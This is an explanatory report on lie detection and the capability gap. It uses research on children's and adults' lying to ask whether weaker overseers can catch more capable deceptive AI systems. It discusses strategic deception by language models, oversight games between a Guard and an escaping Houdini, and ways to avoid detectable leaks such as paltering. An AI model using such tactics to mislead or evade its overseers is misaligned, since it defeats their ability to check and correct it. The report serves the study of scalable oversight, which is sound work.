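# Can a Weaker Overseer Catch a Stronger Deceiver? Lie Detection and the Capability Gap

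## The question and how detectability is measured

Psychologists who study how children lie often use an experiment in which an adult hides a toy, asks the child not to peek, and leaves the room or turns away while a camera records the child. Afterwards the adult asks whether the child looked. Trum describes one such exchange in a profile of the psychologist Victoria Talwar for McGill University's news site. The child denies having looked, guesses that the toy is a red dog, and, when asked why, says "Because I saw it!"

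The denial alone is weak evidence, because a child who had kept the rule would give the same answer. The child is caught by revealing something that a child who kept the rule could not know. In *Semantic Leakage Enables Lie Detection*, Yeter, Kooi and colleagues (2024) use the term "semantic leakage" for giving information that one could not have if one were telling the truth.

AI systems can also give false accounts of what they have done or what they are able to do, and the people and programs that check those accounts may be less capable than the systems they check. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, which Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, describe as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. Could an overseer in that position count on slips like the child's? More generally, does the chance of catching a deceiver depend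 on how much more able the deceiver is than the detector, meaning the person, model or procedure that judges whether deception took place? (An overseer is a detector that also has responsibility for the deceiver's conduct.)

### What counts as deception

A deceiver, in this report, is a person or AI system that tries to make another believe something the deceiver takes to be false. The traditional definition in philosophy is slightly stricter. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, so a failed attempt doesn't count. This report includes failed attempts because a liar whom the detector catches has usually failed, and a study of detection has to cover those cases.

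A person can deceive without making a false statement, for example by packing a bag as if for a holiday, wearing a wedding ring while unmarried, keeping silent, or paltering, which is making a true statement chosen for the falsehood it implies. Lying is a narrower category. In *Did you lie?*, a study of lie detectors for language models, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use a definition common in their field: making a false statement while believing it to be false. A detector that does well on such lies may still miss palters.

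A speaker who does not know that a statement is false cannot be said to be lying, as Lewis (2015) points out in *Origins of Lying*. Small children often make such statements. In *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022) found that 65 of the 163 toddlers who had not peeked said that they had. These children had nothing obvious to gain, and the most likely explanation is that toddlers tend to answer yes to an adult's question. False denials are also hard to interpret. *Young children's emerging ability to make false statements* raises the possibility that, because children first use "no" to express what they want, a toddler's false denial may be closer to "I wish I hadn't peeked" than to a claim about the past.

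With language models, two further cases need to be distinguished from lies. Suppose engineers train a model to output that the sky is green. If the model still believes otherwise, Cooney and colleagues count the output as a lie. But if the training changed the model's belief, the output is false but sincere. Or the model may have learned only a conditioned reflex, producing those words in response to that question with no internal sense of asserting anything false.

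Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, place such reflexes on a scale taken from animal research. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player expects the opponent to conclude. One way to tell the last two cases apart is to change the audience. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who has plainly stopped believing it, habit is the better explanation. Smith and colleagues reason similarly that a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice is probably carrying out a trained response, with no aim concerning what Alice believes. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts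 to cause a false belief to accomplish some outcome. This kind matters most for oversight because a system that adjusts to what its overseer believes may also adjust to the overseer's checks.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a still simpler example, a program that flips two coins. One coin determines whether it prints that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it prints that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the program announces a trade and a cover-up, but nothing in it selects the cover-up for its effect on anyone's beliefs. Shkolnikov proposes checking whether a model makes false statements more often when they bring an advantage. Falsely denying a trade protects the gains, while falsely confessing to one gains nothing, so a model that favours the false denial but not the false confession is showing more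 than inaccuracy.

All of these checks require some way to find out what a model believes, which is itself a hard problem. This problem affects every detector's score, because the score depends on correctly labelled test cases. If half of the supposed lies in a test are really reflexes, a detector that correctly does not flag them will get a misleadingly low score.

### Detectability and its measures

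Detectability is how well a given detector, with given evidence, separates deceptive from honest cases. The same lie can be easy or hard to catch depending on the detector and the evidence. Suppose a child lies about having peeked at a covered toy. An adult who asks only whether the child peeked has almost no evidence. One who also asks what the toy was has a good chance of catching the lie, and one who has watched the camera footage hardly needs to ask. Asking about the toy helps only if the adult knows which toy was under the cover, since otherwise the adult can't tell a correct answer from a wild guess.

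To put numbers on this, suppose that a detector judges 100 lies and 100 honest statements. It flags 70 of the lies and 20 of the honest statements. Its hit rate, the share of deceptive cases that it flags, is 0.70. Its false-alarm rate, the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags, is 0.20. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught (0.70) and the share of honest statements cleared (0.80):

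(0.70 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.75

Coin-flipping gives 0.5. So does flagging everything, which catches every lie and clears nobody.

Balanced accuracy does not depend on how common lies are, but a flag is less likely to be correct when lies are rare. If the same detector judges 10,000 statements, of which 100 are lies, it will flag 70 lies and 1,980 honest statements, so only about 3% of its flags will be correct.

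Many detectors produce a suspicion score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Raising the threshold lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance across all thresholds. The curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate at each threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, counting ties as half. Chance is again 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. For a detector that can only flag or clear, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so the detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.75.

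AUROC includes thresholds that would produce far too many false alarms to be usable, so researchers also report the hit rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. That hit rate is sensitive to how they set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues re-examined an earlier detector that reads a model's internal activity and had a published hit rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the hit rate was 73.2%.

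Yeter and colleagues gave 125 adults short crime stories, each ending with a suspect's reply, and wrote a leak into every untruthful reply. In one story, a woman suspected of taking a wallet answers that nobody would steal in such a crowd, "Especially not for so little money", although nobody has mentioned how much the wallet held. The adults judged the suspect guilty in 89% of the cases with a leak and in 18% of the cases written as truthful. Balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.86, below the 89% that the paper gives as the adults' accuracy in detecting lies. This score applies to lies with a planted leak, and the experiment was not designed to measure how often liars leak information on their own.

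Leaks can also mislead, so a detector that treats every leak as proof of lying will sometimes accuse an honest child. In the study by Białecka-Pikul and colleagues, 60 toddlers truthfully denied having peeked, but 5 of them then named the hidden bear, probably by guessing. Of the 12 who had peeked and denied it, only 2 named the bear. A rule that flags any child who denies peeking and then names the bear would have a hit rate of 0.17 in this group, a false-alarm rate of 0.08 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.54, barely better than chance. These counts are small, and the researchers doubt that toddlers' denials are deliberate lies at all.

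### Three kinds of capability gap

A capability gap is a difference in ability between deceiver and detector. The phrase can refer to a gap in general ability, in skill at the particular deception or detection, or, more loosely, in access to information. One kind of gap can exist without the others, so an argument that switches between these meanings will be flawed.

Engels and colleagues separate general ability from skill explicitly. They treat oversight as a game between a "Houdini", which tries to get past the overseer, and a "Guard", typically the less capable player, which tries to stop it. Every model has a general rating, for which they use its score on a public leaderboard, and separate ratings for how well it plays Guard and Houdini in each game. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, so the chance that the Guard wins depends on the difference between the two players' ratings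 at that game:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

Here E_H is the Houdini's rating and E_G the Guard's. A Guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

General ability matters only through its effect on these game ratings, and Engels and colleagues model that effect as a curve with three parts. Below some minimum, more general ability makes no difference. A slightly brighter toddler, for example, still loses at chess. In the middle range, each extra point of general rating adds a fixed number of points to the game rating. Above an upper limit, the curve is flat again, as in tic-tac-toe, where two superintelligent players will always draw. The same gap in general ability can therefore mean a large gap in game skill, a small one or none. Guards and Houdinis have separate curves, so a Guard can have less general ability than a Houdini but a higher game rating.

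An overseer can be more capable than the system it oversees and still lack access to the information it needs to judge that system's output. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an essay on how to reward an AI system for doing its best, gives the example of a system that solves a Sudoku puzzle and outputs part of the solution. A smarter overseer cannot tell that this part belongs to any complete solution, because it has not gone through the reasoning that the system used to solve the puzzle.

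Any claim about a capability gap also has to state who is stronger, and at what. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) specifies this by assumption in its formal model. A judge chooses an answer after two AI consultants have given theirs, and each party has a capability, κ, that determines how often it would be right on its own. The basic assumption is that the judge is weaker than the better consultant, κ_J < max(κ₁, κ₂). A stronger version makes the judge weaker than both, κ_J < min(κ₁, κ₂). In both versions, κ measures how often a party finds the right answer, so skill at deceiving or at noticing deception would need a separate measure.

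In the experiments with children, the adult has more general ability and far more practice with lies, and the camera gives the experimenter better information. In the AI case people fear, the deceiver instead has more general ability than its overseer, and possibly more skill at the deception in question. Either side could have better information in that case, since the system may know things about its task that the overseer does not, and the overseer may hold records that the system has never seen.

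### The argument in five premises

The argument that weaker overseers cannot catch stronger deceivers starts from what happens as children get older and applies it to machines. It has five premises.

1. Skill at lying rises with general ability. A child who becomes more able overall also becomes better at inventing a false story and at keeping later statements consistent with it, which psychologists call leakage control.
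2. Detectors catch liars through leaks, and skill removes leaks. A sufficiently skilled liar says only what an honest speaker in the same position could have said.
3. A detector's ability cannot make up for a missing leak, and a weak detector misses some of the leaks that remain. The first half sets a limit for every detector, however clever. The second half puts the weaker ones at a further disadvantage.
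4. AI deceivers are like children in these respects. Their skill at lying grows with their general ability, and it shows itself in the same way, as fewer leaks.
5. No other evidence open to a weaker overseer survives the gap. "Other evidence" covers answers to follow-up questions, records of what the system did, and the system's written reasoning and internal activity. Without this premise the argument would show only that a weaker overseer cannot rely on leaks.

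The conclusion is that weaker overseers cannot catch stronger deceivers. Once the deceiver is far enough ahead, the overseer flags lies no more often than honest statements, so its balanced accuracy falls to 0.5 whatever evidence it consults.

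## How children's lies give them away, and how this changes with age

Psychologists' observations of children are the starting point for the argument's claims that skill at lying rises with ability and that this skill removes leaks. Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design, the temptation resistance paradigm. The exchange about the red dog comes from one such experiment.

### The forbidden toy and the hidden camera

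The psychologists Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee published an influential version in 2002, described in *It takes one to know one* (Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, 2025). The experimenter shows the child one toy, asks the child to guess the next one, and leaves the room. Most children peek at the next toy, and many of them deny it afterwards. The experimenter then asks what the child thinks the toy is, as if the guessing game were still going on.

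To keep up the denial, a child who peeked has to pretend not to know what the toy is, by naming a wrong toy or saying "I don't know".

The researchers can use the camera footage to label each denial as true or false, without relying on the child's word. Nobody has told the children to lie, so those who lie do so for their own reasons.

For older children, researchers usually replace the toy with a quiz. Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007) asked 172 children aged 6 to 11 not to look at the answer to a trivia question, then left them alone with it. In such studies, researchers ask follow-up questions about what the child knows or how the child came to know it.

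Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, point out that the design captures three separate acts: cheating, lying about it, and keeping the lie up under questioning. The rate of lying is the share of peekers who deny having peeked. One simple measure of skill is the share of those deniers whose later answers fit the denial. Of the 196 children aged 9 to 11 they tested, 80 peeked and 68 of those denied it, a rate of 85%. Skill at keeping a lie up could therefore be measured only in these 68 children, about a third of the sample.

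The argument about overseers depends on how skillfully children lie, because a change in how often they lie doesn't make any particular lie easier or harder to catch.

### How often children lie

The rate of lying rises during the preschool years. *Truthful but Misleading* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) summarizes an early version of the experiment, published in 1989, in which 38% of the three-year-olds who peeked denied it, 38% confessed, and the rest gave no spoken answer. In Talwar and Lee's 2002 study, among the children who peeked, about half of the three-year-olds confessed, while most of the seven-year-olds lied.

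The rise in lying stops during the school years. Talwar, Gordon and Lee found that the older children in their sample peeked less often, and that those who did peek were no more likely to lie than younger peekers. Evans and Lee (2011), in *Verbal Deception From Late Childhood to Middle Adolescence*, left 8- to 16-year-olds alone with the answers to a test. Lying was less common among the 41 children aged 11 to 13 and the 34 aged 14 to 16 than among the 33 aged 8 to 10. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with Chinese pupils aged 6 to 18, the odds of lying among the 51 who peeked fell by about a fifth with each year of age.

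How often children lie also depends on the situation. UC San Diego's *Lied-to children more likely to cheat and lie* describes an experiment in which an adult had lied to some of the children beforehand. Among five- to seven-year-olds who had not been lied to, about 60% peeked and about 60% of the peekers lied. Among those who had been lied to, nearly 80% peeked and nearly 90% of the peekers lied. The share of children who both peeked and lied was therefore about 36% in the first group and about 70% in the second. One brief encounter with a dishonest adult probably changed what these children thought was acceptable rather than making them much more able.

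How often people lie and how well they lie also peak at different ages. Evelyne Debey and colleagues tested 1,005 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 77, using simple general-knowledge questions to measure how well they could lie. The British Psychological Society's *How do lying skill and frequency change through life* (2015) reports that teenagers lied most often, but that people aged 18 to 29 lied best, with skill declining gradually after that. This decline suggests that lying skill doesn't depend only on accumulated experience.

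### How well they keep a lie up

Very young liars are often easy to catch. The British Psychological Society reports that in a study of toddlers by Evans and Lee, 76% of those who lied about peeking at a toy named it when asked what it was. An adult who flagged every child who denied peeking and then named the toy would have had a hit rate of 0.76 without judging facial expressions. The false-alarm rate would depend on how often honest children guessed right.

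This figure is hard to reconcile with the results of Białecka-Pikul and colleagues, whose 2.5-year-old liars rarely named the hidden bear. That group was very small, but the contrast is a reason not to treat the absence of a leak as a sign of skill. A toddler who didn't take in what the toy was, or who isn't paying attention to the question, keeps the secret by accident. Not naming the toy is evidence of control only if the child knows what it is and understands the question.

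Preschoolers still often give their lies away. Yeter and colleagues note that children under five in Talwar and Lee's 2002 study often named the toy after denying that they had peeked, and cite Polak and Harris (1999) for the same pattern. School-age children hide their lies better. In the 2007 trivia study, many of the 6- to 11-year-old liars still contradicted their denials under questioning, but the older ones did so less.

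Talwar and Lee (2008) organised these findings into a model with three levels, which Yeter and colleagues summarise as follows.

- **Primary lies** appear at around age two. The child denies a misdeed, but probably without any aim of changing what the listener believes.
- **Secondary lies** appear between three and four. The child means to deceive and tries to look honest while denying the misdeed. Most children at this level still leak when an adult asks a follow-up question.
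- **Tertiary lies** appear between six and eight. The child fits the lie to what the listener knows and is better able to keep later answers consistent with it.

The evidence for deliberate deception is weakest at the first level. *Young children's emerging ability to make false statements* points out that researchers had paid very little attention to when children become able to knowingly say something false, even without meaning to deceive. A child who can't yet do this can't lie in the full sense, even if what they say is false.

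The model supports the claim that skill removes leaks, at least for the leak the experimenter has set up, but it doesn't show that the capability gap between child and adult is what matters. A seven-year-old is still far less able than the experimenter in almost every respect, and may already have stopped naming the toy. Between four and seven, the child becomes more able relative to the demands of the question, while the adult's question and ability stay the same. Feigning ignorance about a toy has a ceiling, like tic-tac-toe in the model by Engels and colleagues. "I don't know" is already a perfect answer, so a much more able deceiver could not improve on it. The ceiling would presumably be much higher on a harder test, such as an hour of questions about a made-up journey.

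### What feigning ignorance requires

Suppose a girl has peeked at a toy rabbit and told the experimenter that she didn't look. The experimenter then asks what she thinks the toy is. She needs inhibitory control to hold back "rabbit", the first answer that comes to mind. She also needs working memory to remember both her claim and the truth while she thinks of another answer. Both are part of executive functioning, a group of mental skills that people use to direct their thoughts and actions towards a goal.

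She also has to see why "rabbit" would be a mistake. To deny peeking, she only has to understand that the experimenter can falsely believe she did not peek. This is first-order belief understanding, which children usually acquire between four and five. To answer the follow-up question, she also has to understand that if the experimenter believes her denial, the experimenter believes the child doesn't know what the toy is. Her answer has to fit that belief about her own beliefs, which takes second-order belief understanding. Children acquire this somewhere between five and nine. Both are parts of theory of mind, the ability to understand that other people's beliefs and wishes can differ from one's own and that beliefs can be false.

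Yeter and colleagues tested second-order understanding with a story about a brother and sister. Kevin puts his chocolate in a drawer, and Marieke moves it to the toy box. Kevin sees her do this through the window, but she doesn't notice him. The test question is where Marieke thinks Kevin will look for the chocolate, and the correct answer is the drawer. A child who says "the toy box" has kept track of what Kevin knows but not of what Marieke thinks he knows.

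Several studies find that children who do well on such tasks keep up their lies better. In the 2007 trivia study, the liars with higher second-order scores gave more consistent answers. *The Development of Lie-telling* (Williams, 2015) found the same with polite lies. Williams gave 79 children aged 6 to 12 a disappointing present, which tempts children to say they like it. The children who lied had better working memory and inhibitory control than those who told the truth, and the ones who kept up the lie throughout the questioning had better second-order belief understanding. Because the pattern holds for both selfish and polite lies, it is less likely to be a quirk of the peeking game.

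Prodan and colleagues studied an even more advanced ability, understanding that two people can reasonably interpret the same thing differently. In one test, they showed children an ambiguous drawing and asked what two people who knew nothing about it would think it was. Children who were better at this kind of reasoning also maintained their lies better. The researchers suggest that it could help a child adjust a story to different listeners. For example, a pupil who pretends to have been ill might try the story on a new classmate but not on a teacher who will ask the pupil's mother.

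Williams found a different pattern in 65 children aged two and a half to three and a half, 29% of whom lied about peeking. The liars did better than the truth-tellers on tests of inhibitory control and planning, but no better on theory of mind. This would be expected if just saying "no" requires little insight into the listener's mind.

Inhibitory control can also keep children from doing something they would want to lie about. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues followed 252 children from the age of one and a half and found that those with poor inhibitory control at two were six times as likely to peek at two and a half. The children with the best control obeyed the adult and truthfully said they hadn't peeked. Better self-control can therefore remove a child's reason to lie, even though it would also help the child lie well.

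### Whether these abilities cause better lying

These are all correlations, and many things improve together as a child grows. Testing the same children repeatedly gives better evidence of cause, because it shows which abilities come before a change in lying. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart. The children were on average just under four years old at the start.

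Zhao and colleagues measured lying with a game. The child hid a sticker under one of two cups, and the experimenter asked where it was. The experimenter always looked under the cup the child indicated, so the child kept the sticker only by pointing to the wrong one. Over ten rounds, the children misled the experimenter an average of 4.6 times in the first session, 6.2 in the second and 8.4 in the third. The researchers then examined whether a child's abilities in one session predicted lying in the next, controlling for age, vocabulary and how much the child had already been lying.

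| Ability in an earlier session | Did it predict more lying in a later session? |
|---|---|
| Understanding that people want different things | Yes, from the first session to the second (β = 0.23, p = 0.012) |
| Understanding that others may not know what one knows | Marginally, from the second to the third (β = 0.19, p = 0.056) |
| Inhibitory control | Marginally, from the second to the third (β = 0.19 in size, p = 0.063) |
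| Understanding that people hold different beliefs | No |
| First-order false-belief understanding | No |
| Working memory | No |

β is the strength of the prediction on a standardised scale, where 0 means none. The failure of false-belief understanding is awkward for the usual account, which holds that children begin to lie once they grasp that they can plant a false belief in someone else's mind. In this game many children were misleading the experimenter well before they could pass the standard test. In the first session they did so on almost half of the rounds, although only 10% of them passed it.

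The positive results are fragile too. In the first session 91% of the children already understood that people want different things, so the one clearly significant effect depends on a comparison with the roughly nine children who failed that task. The other two effects narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance, p < 0.05. By the third session the children were lying on most rounds, which left little room for further differences.

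A bigger limitation for the question of detectability is that the game did not measure how convincing a lie was. The experimenter believed every child and asked no follow-up question, so a clumsy lie earned as many stickers as a convincing one. The study therefore helps explain when children start to lie but offers little evidence about what makes them good at it.

Experiments that train children are stronger evidence, because the researchers change the ability themselves. In one described by Zhao and colleagues, three-year-olds who could not yet lie began to lie after they were taught mental-state concepts. In another, children with better theory of mind and executive functioning learned to deceive faster. But teaching children to deceive has also improved their theory of mind and executive functioning, so the influence may run both ways. In Zhao and colleagues' own data, more lying in the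 second session predicted *worse* performance in the third on a task about how a mistaken person will feel. If lying generally exercised a child's understanding of other minds, it should have predicted better performance.

An earlier longitudinal study found no relation between children's tendency to lie and either group of abilities. Its participants were already over four and a half years old, on average, when it began. Zhao and colleagues suggest that almost every child can lie by this age, so differences in ability no longer determine which children do.

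There is fairly good evidence that some specific abilities help children begin lying. Second-order belief understanding plausibly improves leakage control, since we can say exactly how a child would use it, but the evidence is correlational. Neither claim establishes a link with general ability, which the argument about overseers requires. Zhao and colleagues' predictors still had an effect after the analysis controlled for age and vocabulary, so they captured something narrower than a child's overall development.

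### Why more able liars are not always harder to catch

Children also gain control over different parts of a lie at different times. *Comparing a Perceptual and an Automated Vision-Based Method for Lie Detection* reviews research suggesting that children between three and seven control their faces and voices well enough that, in most studies, adults detect their lies at or slightly above chance. Some research finds that children who are lying smile slightly more and sound more positive than children who are telling the truth. Other results conflict with this, including one study in which children aged seven to nine gave themselves away through eye contact. But if most studies are right, a four-year-old may look honest and still reveal his lie by naming the toy he says he never saw.

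Skill at lying also does not keep rising steadily with age. Evans and Lee judged the sophistication of lies by whether participants concealed knowledge they could only have gained by cheating. They found no significant difference between the age groups from 8 to 16, but more sophisticated lies were associated with better executive functioning.

There are at least two possible explanations for the missing age effect. The study may have been too small to detect an effect, since each age group had only 33 to 41 children and only those who both peeked and lied counted. The mix of children who choose to lie may also change with age. Prodan and colleagues note that school-age children weigh the risk of discovery and may confess when they expect to be caught. If this becomes more or less common with age, the liars in different age groups will not be comparable. Suppose that ten children peek and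 only five of them could keep up a lie. If all ten lie, half of the liars leak. If the five poor liars expect to be caught and confess, none of the remaining liars leak, although no child has become better at lying.

Evans and Lee's own results count somewhat against this second explanation, because executive functioning was not significantly related to the decision to lie. But Prodan and colleagues found that children who better understood how people can interpret the same thing differently were more likely both to cheat and to lie. Social understanding may therefore affect which children lie, even if self-control does not.

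Motivation and practice can matter as well. Trum describes Talwar and Lee's comparison of two schools in West Africa. At one, teachers slapped pupils for wrong answers and spanked them for misbehaving, while the other used methods such as time-outs. Many pupils at the gentler school didn't lie at all, and those who did mostly told unsophisticated lies, while pupils at the harsher school lied often and well. Talwar's explanation is that harsh punishment gives children a strong reason to learn to lie well. The children weren't randomly assigned to the schools, so other differences between them may have contributed. But if the explanation is even partly right, two children of equal general ability can differ greatly in how hard they are to catch.

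### Older children mislead with the truth

Children can avoid giving a lie away by keeping the false story consistent or by saying as little as possible that anyone could check. Hu and colleagues designed an experiment that shows the second strategy. They told 79 pupils that they would hear animal sounds and could win better prizes by naming more of the animals. A laptop behind each child showed pictures of the animals, and the children were not to turn round. After a few practice trials, the experimenter's phone rang, as planned, and he left the room. The laptop kept filming, with a cartoon sticker over the camera's indicator light.

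Five of the ten sounds came from a machine, not an animal, and they played while the screen showed a dolphin, a woodpecker, a leopard, a sika deer and a dinosaur. A child who wrote down "sika deer" had therefore almost certainly looked at the screen. The experimenter said that this one was difficult and asked, "How did you guess correctly?"

The 51 children who had peeked gave three kinds of answer, and some gave more than one. Thirty-seven credited their own knowledge or reasoning, for instance by saying they had seen the creature on a nature programme. Thirteen said they had been lucky. Eight changed the subject with a remark such as "The sound was not clear." Children as young as six could give the first kind of answer, and its use did not change significantly with age. But each additional year of age raised the odds of claiming luck by about 28% and of changing the subject by about 30%.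 These estimates are rough because so few children used either strategy, and the plausible range for luck is 5% to 56% a year.

Hu and colleagues consider the luck answer more advanced because it is harder to disprove. If a pupil who cheated in an exam claims to have worked hard, a teacher can look into it, but nobody can prove that the pupil was not lucky. The child who says that the sound was not clear is even harder to catch. That answer is a palter, a true statement meant to mislead, so a detector that looks for false statements would have nothing to flag.

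Children who confessed weren't always honest either. Five admitted to peeking but then gave a misleading account of how they had got the answers, and six understated how many times they had looked. A partial confession like this could easily persuade an adult to stop asking.

These findings extend the claim that skill removes leaks, because a child can remove them by choosing what to talk about as well as by keeping a false story straight. But the older children's better explanations didn't help them with the experimenter, because they had already written down the names of animals that no one could have recognised from the sounds. The experimenter knew where the sounds came from and did not need to ask anything. An adult who didn't know would have had to judge the explanation alone, and an honest child might also have said "I just guessed it".

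## What a detector gains from being more able

An adult who did not know where the sounds in Hu and colleagues' game came from would still have far more general ability than the child and many more years' experience of hearing lies. If these advantages were enough, adults would be good at telling children's lies from their truths just by watching and listening. The third premise of the argument about overseers implies that the advantages are not enough, because a detector's ability cannot make up for a missing leak.

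### Adults judging children

A 2017 meta-analysis by Jennifer Gongola, Nicholas Scurich and Jodi Quas found that adults' accuracy in judging whether children were lying was equal to chance (Palo Alto University, *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*). In Live Science's *Adults Usually Can't Catch Kids in a Lie*, Gongola describes the advantage of professionals as "really slim". She adds that most of the adults did not know the children they judged, and that parents or teachers might do better with children they know.

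Warren, Dodd and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Children's Lies*, chose a topic on which they expected adults to detect lies well. Eight children who had recently needed emergency treatment for painful injuries, such as broken bones, described what had happened in a long interview. Another 24 children, who had never had such an injury, made up a story about one and answered the same questions. Eight invented the story on the spot, eight had a day to prepare, and eight practised with a parent twice a day for four days. All the children were aged 8 to 14. Each of 514 university students then read one transcript and judged whether the child was lying.

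| Type of account | Share of readers who judged it a lie |
|---|---|
| True | 52% |
| Invented on the spot | 50% |
| Invented with a day to prepare | 50% |
| Invented and practised with a parent | 26% |

The students were as suspicious of the injured children as of those who had prepared alone, and they believed the coached liars most. For coached lies, balanced accuracy was about 0.37, well below chance. Students with more experience with children were more confident but no more accurate, although only 8% of the students were parents.

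The coached lies are a poor test of the gap between adult and child, because the parents brought an adult's ability to the deception. Coaching might also make any account more convincing, and the study had no coached truth-tellers for comparison. The lies that children told without help are more informative, because the students still could not tell them from the truth. Warren and colleagues suggest that injuries may be too familiar a subject. A child who has never broken an arm has probably heard about it from a friend who has, so the invented story may contain no mistakes for an adult to notice.

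Adults sometimes do better than this. In an experiment from *Comparing a Perceptual and an Automated Vision-Based Method for Lie Detection*, Portuguese six- and seven-year-olds hid an object and answered an adult's questions about it. They told the truth in one round and, at another adult's urging, lied in the next two. Twenty students in the Netherlands watched silent clips and judged as lies 63% of those from the first lying round, 61% from the second and 43% from the truthful round, a balanced accuracy of about 0.6. A second group of 19 students scored about 0.58.

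These students heard no words, so they could not have noticed semantic leakage and must have picked up something in the children's faces or movements. A lie without a verbal leak can therefore sometimes be detected. But the signal was weak and partly misleading. The students tended to suspect children who moved more, but the children moved significantly more than in the truthful round only when they lied for the second time.

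### Why some judges are hardly better than others

Adults are about as bad at judging whether other adults are lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges without special training or aids. On average, the judges correctly classified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which gives a hit rate of 0.47, a false-alarm rate of 0.39 and a balanced accuracy of 0.54.

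Some judges could still be very good even with an average this low, so Bond and DePaulo compared how much judges differ from one another with how much speakers do in a second meta-analysis, published in 2008. They estimated that the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about seven times larger for speakers than for judges, as Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022) report in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*. Levine and his colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Aamodt and Custer that found no correlation between judges' accuracy and their cognitive ability, education, age or experience. The result for cognitive ability is the most relevant to the argument about overseers because it concerns general ability.

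Levine, Daiku and Masip also had data from an experiment in which 50 people took turns as speakers and judges. Each speaker answered eight short questions, such as one about a favourite holiday destination, and lied in about half of the answers. Everyone then judged everyone else, which produced 19,348 usable judgements. Average accuracy was 55%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between speakers and 3 between judges. Even the 3 points overstate how much the judges differed in skill, because each made at most 392 judgements, and luck alone would give equally skilled judges a standard deviation of about 2.5 points over that many.

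*It's the deceiver, not the receiver* describes two experiments that gave the same pattern. Judges heard the statements in a foreign language in one experiment and in their own language in the other.

Timothy Levine explains these results by supposing that there are a few transparent liars, who lie very badly and usually give themselves away. Most people lie fairly well, and how honest they look is unrelated to whether they are telling the truth. Judges catch the transparent few and guess about everyone else. Average accuracy is then slightly above chance, and a more perceptive judge can do little better.

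Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message*, object that earlier studies had not separated a person's skill at lying from how convincing a particular lie was. They reanalysed judgements of videos in which 80 students and staff at an American university each made four statements about people they knew, two true and two false. Young (2023), in *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing*, reports that almost 3,000 people judged 16 statements each and were right about 51% of the time. They judged 31% of the lies and 29% of the truths to be lies.

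Differences between statements explained 21% of the variation in whether a judgement was correct. Most of that came from the judges' tendency to believe what they heard, which made them right about true statements far more often than about false ones. Differences between speakers did not explain accuracy, and differences between judges explained less than 0.01% of the variation.

This result is a problem for the argument's first premise, since it gives no sign that some adults are generally harder to catch than others. But it does not rule out differences in lying skill. Young notes that the speakers were all young adults, many of them psychology students, who may have varied little in social skills. Averaging over truths and lies can also hide a good liar. If someone always looks honest, judges will be right about their true statements and wrong about their false ones, so overall accuracy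 will be near 50%.

Levine disagrees with Volz and colleagues about whether the liar or the particular lie matters more, but in both sets of data the judge matters very little. However, the judges were all adults, mostly trying to tell whether strangers in short recordings were lying, so the studies cannot rule out that a far more able detector would notice signs that every human judge misses.

The signs available to human judges are weak. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) concludes that this weakness, more than people's mistaken ideas about how liars behave, is the main limit on accuracy. It recommends increasing the differences between liars and truth-tellers instead of teaching people what to look for. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 88 behavioural cues in which liars and truth-tellers overlapped by 96%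 on the typical cue.

Even so, people fail to make full use of the cues that do work. In experiments by Verschuere and colleagues, judges who could use any cue performed at chance. Other judges were told to rate only how detailed a statement was, and in two of the studies their ratings separated lies from truths with 65% to 67% accuracy. In another study, four interviewers questioned 44 people and accepted a statement as true if they rated its detail at six or more out of ten. They correctly judged 91% of the truthful people and 67% of the liars.

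So a detector can do better without a semantic leak. But the improvement came from ignoring most of the evidence, and a less able detector could follow the same rule. The rule also works only when liars give less detail than truth-tellers. In the study by Warren and colleagues, invented accounts had about as much detail as true ones, so the rule would probably have failed there.

Information can help much more than ability or a good rule. In an experiment reported in *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), judges detected lies almost perfectly when they knew what incentives the speakers had to lie.

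### When the lie leaks

In the crime-story experiment by Yeter and colleagues, adults caught 89% of the lies with a planted leak and wrongly flagged 18% of the baseline statements. They were far more accurate than the judges in any of these meta-analyses, but here too it made little difference who was judging. Age, proficiency in English and how easy people said it was to spot lies did not predict how many leaking lies they caught.

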